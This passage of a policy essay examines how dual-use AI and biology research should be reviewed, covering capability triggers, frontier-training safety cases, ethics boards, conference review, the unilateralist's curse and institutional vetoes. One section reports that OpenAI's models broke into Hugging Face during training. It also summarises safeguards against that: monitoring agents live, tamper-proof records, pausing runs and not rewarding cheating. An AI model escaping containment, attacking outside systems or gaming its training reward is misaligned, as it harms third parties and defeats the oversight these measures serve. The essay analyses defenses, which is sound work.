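However, precise criteria bring back some of the weaknesses of a list. If the rule covers only increases in transmissibility of tenfold or more, a researcher can plan for an eightfold one. An AI reviewer would apply the rule consistently, but it would also repeat the same mistake at every institution that used it. Even with an objective measure of transmissibility, someone must still decide how much of an increase is too much. Precise criteria seem most useful for the quick first check, with experts free to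 call in a project that worries them even if it meets none of the criteria.

### Safety cases for models nobody can fully predict

Early review of a biological model relies on knowing what its developers are trying to build. Developers of a general-purpose model are trying to make it better at nearly everything, so reviewers can infer little from that goal about which dangerous abilities will appear.

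One response is to test for dangerous abilities as they emerge. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and must have sufficient safeguards before deployment. A "Critical" model could create new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development as well. These triggers rely on measurement instead of prediction, but a model may cross a threshold before anyone runs the test that would show it.

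Safety cases require developers to argue that their work is acceptably safe, even if it has not crossed a threshold. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces these structured arguments to industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning, though developers often discuss it in connection with deployment. A developer that must make a safety case for a training run has to explain why the run would be acceptably safe even if the model turned out to be more capable than expected, and cannot rely only on the fact that nobody has found a danger.

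OpenAI moved towards this approach on September 28, 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. The word "continuing" matters because the model changes during training, so a safety argument that was sound in the first week may not be sound in the fifth.

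The guidelines cover training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should attack their own test environments to find weaknesses, monitor agents live, store records where no agent can alter them, and avoid rewarding models that cheat. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that several senior managers should each be able to veto a run, and that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time. The automatic pause would help with failures like the one before the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI missed several warnings.

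OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. An engineer can list most of the ways a pump might fail, but new and complex behaviour emerges at each new level of AI capability. A weak safety case may be worse than none if managers treat it as proof that the run is safe.

The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, and they mainly address harmful actions by the model itself. A language model gains much of its knowledge of biology earlier, when it learns from text. A team could write a convincing case that its model will not escape during training, even though the model had already learned enough to help someone misuse a pathogen. Tests before deployment might catch this, but by then the team could no longer easily leave the data out.

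OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had gone further, introducing safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. Because each stage has its own trigger, reviewers do not have to foresee everything at the start. The company also judged that responsible developers should currently train frontier models without live internet access.

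OpenAI has since suggested a numerical trigger that all companies could share. InfoCom (2026), a Greek trade publication, reports that OpenAI's leaders want companies to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to exceed an agreed capability limit. The limit would be based largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, along with other tests.

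Perplexity is attractive because developers can calculate it during training without guessing which abilities will appear. But OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. Reviewers might reasonably use perplexity to decide when to look at a model again. It would have to supplement tests of particular abilities, because it does not show whether reviewers should look for help with viruses, hacking or something else.

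### Three models and the triggers that catch them

The differences between these triggers are clearer when they are applied to three kinds of model: EVEScape, which predicts immune escape; Evo 2, a broad model of genomes; and a leading language model.

| Trigger | EVEScape | Evo 2 | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of pathogens and experiments | Only for laboratory work with a listed agent | Same | Same |
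| Anticipated capability | Yes, it is the model's purpose | Uncertain | Likely in broad terms, but hard to specify |
| Sensitive biological data | Depends on whether existing public data count | Probably not, because the developers left out the relevant viruses | A poor fit for ordinary text |
| US policy of July 2026 | No review of what the model can do | Same | Same |
| Safety case for frontier training | No | No | Yes, for reinforcement learning |

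EVEScape is the easiest case for the proposal from Hanke and colleagues because it predicts immune escape, which experts in their sources ranked among the most concerning capabilities. The data trigger is less reliable because such a model can learn from viral sequences that are already public, and Bloomfield and colleagues designed their data levels only for new data. Hanke and colleagues do not make clear whether old data of the same type would trigger a review. It should, because a model learns the same thing from a sequence regardless of when it was collected.

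A review would not necessarily stop EVEScape. Health authorities could use its predictions to prepare vaccines against likely variants, a near-term benefit of the kind the process favours. Reviewers might let the developers publish predictions for viruses already in circulation and restrict the model's use on other viruses with pandemic potential.

Evo 2 exposes a gap between the first two steps of the process. Its developers left out viruses that infect animals and plants, so the data trigger probably would not apply, and because it is a general model of genomes, its purpose does not settle whether it has a capability of concern. Yet other researchers improved its performance on human viruses by training it further. Hanke and colleagues want reviewers to consider how easily someone could modify a model, but only in the risk review, after the model has met a trigger. That question should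 be part of the trigger itself, so that a model someone could easily give a capability of concern gets at least a quick check before its developers post the weights.

The researcher who trains Evo 2 further would need her own review because she would be adding sensitive data. This requirement is sensible for scientists who follow the rules, but an attacker would not ask for a review, so the original developers' decision about access remains the more important control.

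The proposal by Hanke and colleagues does not cover a language model trained on ordinary text, because it defines biological models by their use of data other than natural language. The model's developers can still expect it to be better at biology than the previous version, and that expectation should be enough to trigger tests before release. If a company later trained the model on measurements of dangerous viruses, the data trigger would become useful again, because the company would know what data it was adding and could ask for a review before training began.

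## Who should review research, and with what powers

A company that plans to train a language model on measurements of dangerous viruses could ask for a review first, but it would have to find a suitable reviewer. A good reviewer must understand the work, be independent of it, and have the power to stop it or attach conditions. Few candidates do well on all three, partly because the people who understand a project best often want it to go ahead.

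| Reviewer | Knowledge of the work | Independence from it | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher | Best on the science, often weak on security | None | Complete over her own part, until she publishes |
| Institutional committee | Good on local staff and facilities, uneven on misuse | Partial, since the institution wants the grant and the prestige | Strong inside the institution, none outside it |
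| Conference or journal | Good on methods, but with little time | Fairly good, though reviewers may be friends or rivals | Can refuse to publish finished work |
| Funder | Good, if it consults outside experts | Partial, since it wants its programmes to succeed | Strong before work starts, if the applicant needs the money |
| Independent national body | Good, if it can recruit experts | Good | Depends on the law, and may only be advisory |
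| Regulator | Often the weakest | Good, apart from political and industry pressure | Strongest, and can cover private money |

Governments therefore tend to combine several reviewers. The US policy of July 2026, for example, combines institutional committees, an independent body and the funding agencies.

### Why ethics boards do not fill the role

US universities already have committees that can stop research. An institutional review board, or IRB, must approve most federally funded studies of people before they begin. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) points out that a researcher who goes ahead without approval breaks federal rules and risks sanctions. It would be convenient if these boards could also judge whether someone might misuse a biological AI model.

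Under US federal regulations, an institutional review board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), a statement from a committee that advises the US health department, quotes this rule. Many AI projects never reach a board. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR* that boards such as Stanford's do not count a study as human-subjects research if its topic is an algorithm rather than human behaviour.

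SACHRP wants boards to consider somewhat more than the regulations require. If a volunteer in a vaccine trial could infect her family, it thinks the board should consider the family too, which the regulations don't forbid. But it limits the duty to harms that follow directly from the research. In one of its examples, scientists study aggression in the younger brothers of teenage offenders. The board should consider whether the study would stigmatise the families, but not whether politicians might later use the results to force such families into prevention programmes. Misuse of a published AI model also depends on what other people later decide to do, so it would fall outside the board's responsibility even on this broader view.

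Even if the government deleted the rule, the boards would still lack the right knowledge. Their members are used to judging consent forms and the risks to volunteers, and few could say whether a protein model would help someone make a toxin. They also complain of "mission creep", the gradual addition of duties that distract them from protecting participants. It would be better to give similar power to a separate committee with the relevant expertise.

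### Making money conditional on review

In 2020, Stanford University set up a committee of this kind to run what it calls the Ethics and Society Review. Researchers who want a grant from the university's AI institute must submit a statement describing the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and what they will do about those risks. The institute first chooses the proposals it would like to fund. At least two members of a faculty panel, drawn from fields including computer science, medicine and philosophy, then read each one. The institute releases the money only after the researchers complete the review.

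Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the process, report that in its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for a response from the researchers on all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and three of those ten went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported all 41. The institute had kept the final decision, so the panel could not have stopped a project on its own.

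The panel obtained some changes even though it never refused a project. One team wanted to build a sensor that detects stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to monitor staff. At first the researchers promised only to take privacy seriously. After the panel pressed them, they agreed to explain the sensor's privacy protections, and why these mattered, in every paper from the project. These explanations might influence other engineers, but they would not stop an employer from building a version without the protections.

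Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the process again, and 58 percent said it had influenced the design of their project. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* gives a plausible range of 37 to 77 percent for that figure because so few researchers answered. Bernstein and colleagues add that they did not know the researchers' views on ethics beforehand, and that a few of the researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review.

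Stanford HAI (2024) reported that the programme had since grown to cover more than 160 proposals and $67 million in research funds. Panels or researchers raised deliberate misuse as a risk in 61 percent of the institute's projects. That is too many to treat as research of concern, so a panel like this would need a stricter test to identify the few projects that could contribute to a catastrophe.

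In one project that came close to that category, a team planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. The researchers realised from the examples on the application form that someone could use it to find poisons. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had worked on similar models for years without considering this. The Stanford panel asked for stronger precautions than the team had offered. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and returned to the panel for help. The panel had no ready answer either, and began to develop a framework for the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

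The case is good evidence for reviewing research early, since the team noticed the danger before it had the money to build anything. It also suggests that a general panel needs specialists to consult. Patient coaching suits most projects, but the panel should also be able to reject research of concern.

### Conferences review too late

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, which can review work by people whom no university or funder oversees. NeurIPS, one of the largest, began ethics review in 2020. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), the organisers sent ethics advisers 13 papers that had strong technical reviews but had raised ethical concerns. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their discussion of social impact or removed problematic data.

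A conference relies on its ordinary reviewers to notice which papers need ethics review, and they often disagree. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) describes an experiment in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers separately. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

Reviewers also flag papers unnecessarily and miss others that have problems. NeurIPS (2022) found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of the 419 papers that reviewers had flagged in its main track that year, while a keyword search found others with clear problems that reviewers had missed. The workload makes careful reading harder. Submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). NeurIPS reported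 that reviewers flagged 3.77 percent of submissions in 2023. At that rate, the 2025 conference would have had more than 800 papers to check.

Even a correct ethics flag may not change the research. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) studied the International Conference on Learning Representations, which publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. The study found 446 papers that had received an ethics flag, did not appear at the conference and were later released elsewhere. Of these, 217 had no changes relevant to the concern, and another 153 had mainly changes in wording. Only 76 papers, or 17 percent, had new methods or procedures, such as removing people's identities from the data.

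The study may underestimate the effect of flags because it could not count projects that authors had abandoned, but some of the 76 changes may have been unrelated to the flag. Most flags also concern less extreme dangers. Of the 25 cases that Nishi and colleagues read most closely, only four involved harmful applications, and the rest were about fairness, research practice, or privacy, security and safety.

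Timing explains much of the result. By the time a reviewer sees a paper, its authors have usually collected the data, built the system and run the experiments. Nishi and colleagues found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then abandoned those concessions after a rejection. They recommend an ethics review before the full paper, and a rule requiring authors to tell the next conference, in confidence, about earlier ethics flags.

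Conference review can also come too late for research of concern, because AI researchers often post their papers, and sometimes their model weights, before a conference has made a decision. Review can still catch a dangerous detail in an unpublished paper, but it should not be the main safeguard.

Outsiders also learn little about how conferences use this power. Chen and Hyland, who chaired the NeurIPS ethics committee in 2025, explained that the conference does not publicly label flagged papers, and that researchers whose papers are accepted decide whether to publish their ethics reviews. This protects researchers from unfair suspicion, but it prevents anyone else from checking whether the reviewers were right.

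### Few referrals and little explanation

The United States tried a stronger arrangement for the most dangerous biology research. From late 2017, NIH had to send a health department committee proposals for work on enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The committee included experts from several fields and advised NIH before the agency released any money. As designed, the arrangement did well on knowledge and independence, and its review came much earlier than a conference's.

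By early 2023 the department's committee had reviewed only three projects. Two of them continued Kawaoka's and Fouchier's bird flu research, and the committee cleared both. NIH both funded the research and decided which projects to refer, so outsiders could not tell whether few projects met the definition or NIH was missing some. For example, NIH staff judged that coronavirus experiments the agency had funded in Wuhan through the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance fell outside the definition, so the committee never considered them. Critics later disputed that judgment. Whoever was right, an independent committee is of limited use if the funder controls which projects it sees. It should be able to call in projects that nobody has referred.

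The secrecy of the reviews made matters worse. The public learned from a news report in *Science* in February 2019, not from the government, that the two flu projects could resume. Lipsitch and Inglesby objected in the *Washington Post* that the department had published neither its reasoning nor the names of the reviewers. Officials replied that the reviews contained confidential information from grant applications. Confidentiality justifies removing some passages, but not withholding the decision and the main arguments for it.

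### The unilateralist's curse

So far the case for outside review has been that researchers may be biased or uninformed. Even if every researcher were careful and unselfish, there would be a reason not to let each one decide alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a situation in which several people could each take an action that affects everyone. They all want what is best, but their estimates of the action's value differ. If each acts on her own estimate, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group, and she is the one most likely to have overestimated.

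Suppose N teams could each carry out a harmful project, and each has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe. Then:

chance that at least one team proceeds = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

If ten teams, none of them reckless, each have an independent 10 percent chance of error, the chance that at least one gets the answer wrong is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65 percent. With 20 teams it is 88 percent.

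The calculation assumes that any team can act without the others, that one team is enough to cause the harm, and that the teams make their errors independently. The first two assumptions fit the publication of a dangerous method well, because one team can reveal the secret for everyone. It is more doubtful that the errors are independent. If all ten teams rely on the same faulty safety test, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance that at least one proceeds could be close to 10 percent. Competition raises the chance, since a company that would profit from a project is probably more than 10 percent likely to persuade itself that the project is safe.

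Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The teams could share their evidence, though this may be unwise if the evidence is itself an information hazard. Each team could also allow for the curse by asking how likely it is to be right if every other team has decided against going ahead. Or the teams could defer to a law, an institution or a majority vote. If ten teams voted and their errors were independent, six or more would wrongly approve the project only about once in 7,000 votes. Voting would do much less to correct an error they all shared.

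Who votes also matters. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who thought an activity harmful may never have acquired the means to do it. A scientist who considers enhanced flu viruses too dangerous does not build a laboratory to make them. If only scientists with such laboratories could vote, the result would lean towards approval. A review panel therefore needs some virologists who do not do these experiments, and people who can speak for the public.

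### When one objection is enough

Vetoes create the same problem in reverse. If a valuable project needs ten people's agreement, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of them will block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can defeat a resolution that the others support.

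Research oversight can accumulate vetoes without anyone intending it. A project might need approval from a university committee, a funder, a national body and a journal. If each independently has a 10 percent chance of rejecting a good project, the project will be blocked about 34 percent of the time. Adding members to a panel that votes is therefore less likely to block good research than adding another panel with its own veto.

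Another objection to collective decisions is historical. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, draws on Bostrom and colleagues' admission that the record does not clearly favour conformity. Dissenters have often brought about progress that their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful dissenters better than harmful ones. They also suggest that scholars used to defer too much to authority, so some rashness may have brought them closer to the right balance.

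The objection seems strong when applied to sharing ideas or exposing wrongdoing, but weak when applied to releasing dangerous capabilities. An employee who reveals that her laboratory has hidden an accident gives the public information it needs to protect itself, whereas posting the weights of a model that designs viruses gives everyone a means of causing harm that cannot be taken back. Rules that require collective approval for releasing such a model should explicitly protect people who report safety failures.

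### A proposal for institutional vetoes

In March 2026 Sahoo and colleagues proposed giving institutions formal power to veto some uses of AI research. They argue that without this power, ethics statements let people record concerns that nobody has to act on. They worry mainly about military use and surveillance. The veto would apply when there was a credible risk of, for example, weapons that operate without meaningful human control, mass surveillance of minorities or violations of international law. It would cover the transfer and deployment of research, such as licensing a face recognition system to a government, but not inquiry or publication.

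A sample charter for a university sets up a committee of three researchers, two experts in ethics or policy, two community representatives and a lawyer. Any committee member, faculty member or outside community representative could start a case, and the committee would then have 30 days to decide. A veto would need five of the eight votes, and the committee would publish its decision.

Requiring five votes to veto a project prevents one nervous member of an eight-person committee from blocking good work. If each member has an independent 10 percent chance of misjudging a case, the committee would veto about one good project in 2,300. It would fail to stop about one harmful project in 200, because four mistaken members are enough to prevent a veto. For research that could cause a catastrophe, requiring only four votes would make more sense, because it would swap the two error rates.

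Researchers could appeal to a university board that included outside experts and community representatives. The board could reverse a decision that contained an error of fact or procedure, and the committee would reconsider every veto once a year. These provisions are sensible because later evidence might disprove the risk behind a veto.

The proposal also addresses the risk that a government or powerful group could capture the committee and use it to suppress inconvenient research. Its safeguards include narrow triggers written in advance, fixed terms, public records, international observers and protection from retaliation for people who exercise the veto. The triggers are probably the most useful safeguard. A study of industrial pollution, for example, would not meet any of them, so officials who wanted to suppress it would have to misapply the rules openly.

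Capture by the university itself is harder to prevent, because it earns money from licences and partnerships and the appeal board is part of the university. An outside appeal body would be more independent. Sahoo and colleagues also want the communities most at risk to control such committees, but their sample charter gives community representatives only two of the eight votes, so the other members could impose or refuse a veto without their support.

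The evidence that vetoes work is mixed. Sahoo and colleagues include a mathematical model in which ethics review succeeds only with a veto. But they assume that a veto makes responsibility fully enforceable, so the model cannot show that a real veto would do so. Their historical comparisons are more informative. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than the 20 to 30 or more that some once predicted, and international inspections are probably part of the reason. AI models are harder to track than uranium, which inspectors can count, because a university that has licensed a model may never learn who copied it.

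The proposal's scope is the main obstacle to using it for research of concern. Exempting publication protects freedom of inquiry, but it would also exempt a paper with instructions for making a virus more transmissible. For AI models, the line between publication and transfer is unclear because posting the weights does both. Sahoo and colleagues apply the exemption inconsistently, since one of their sample grant conditions requires a committee to review research before publication. A version for research of concern should cover model weights and detailed dangerous methods while leaving general findings unrestricted. It would restrict expression more than the original proposal, so a fast and independent appeal would matter even more.

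### Developers who move or pay for themselves

Reviewers can enforce their decisions only if they control something the developer needs, and a company that pays for its own research does not need a grant. Zhang (2026), in *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, notes that small private laboratories, contract research companies and amateur biologists may also work outside any institution's oversight. Large AI companies have internal committees, but these answer to managers who want to release products. Embedded assessors can provide some independence, but for now they need the company's permission.

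A law can close this gap by applying to the activity, whoever pays for it. Denmark, for example, requires companies as well as universities to have a licence for work with certain dangerous biological materials. A comparable law for AI could require independent review before anyone trains or releases a model with a capability of concern. The regulator enforcing it would need outside expertise, perhaps from the national body that reviews government-funded projects.

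Bostrom and colleagues observe that deferring to national law can recreate the unilateralist's curse between countries, because the country with the most favourable view of a project is the most likely to allow it. The problem may be worse in practice than their model suggests, since a developer can seek out that country and move there.

Some projects can relocate much more easily than others. A high-containment laboratory takes years to build and needs trained staff, and a company that trains the largest AI models needs an enormous data centre. A small group with a biological model may need only a few rented computers, which can be anywhere. Threats to relocate are therefore most believable when they come from groups with small models. When a large company threatens to move, legislators should ask what it would have to leave behind.

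Governments can also regulate things that a developer still needs after moving abroad. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that sell AI systems in Europe, wherever they are based. Companies that make DNA can screen orders from foreign customers. Export licences can cover technical information, and the Dutch government required one for Fouchier's flu paper. Online repositories can refuse to host a dangerous model, although Sahoo and colleagues concede that repositories cannot stop people from copying and sharing it elsewhere. Most of these measures work better on a company that wants customers than on a group that gives its model away.

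Some developers will stay where they are and look for a more lenient reviewer. If a harmful project goes to five funders in turn, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of approving it, there is a 41 percent chance that one of them will fund it. The rule that Nishi and colleagues suggest for conferences would help here too. If applicants had to disclose earlier refusals and the reasons for them, the fifth funder would know that four others had seen a problem. It should still decide for itself, or the first refusal would become a veto.

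National review bodies could share their refusals through a confidential international register that leaves out hazardous details. They would first have to agree on which projects to record, and countries that hope to attract researchers might decline to take part. The register would not include developers who never applied for review. To stop them, governments would have to restrict the supplies such developers need to buy, such as synthetic DNA or large amounts of computing power.
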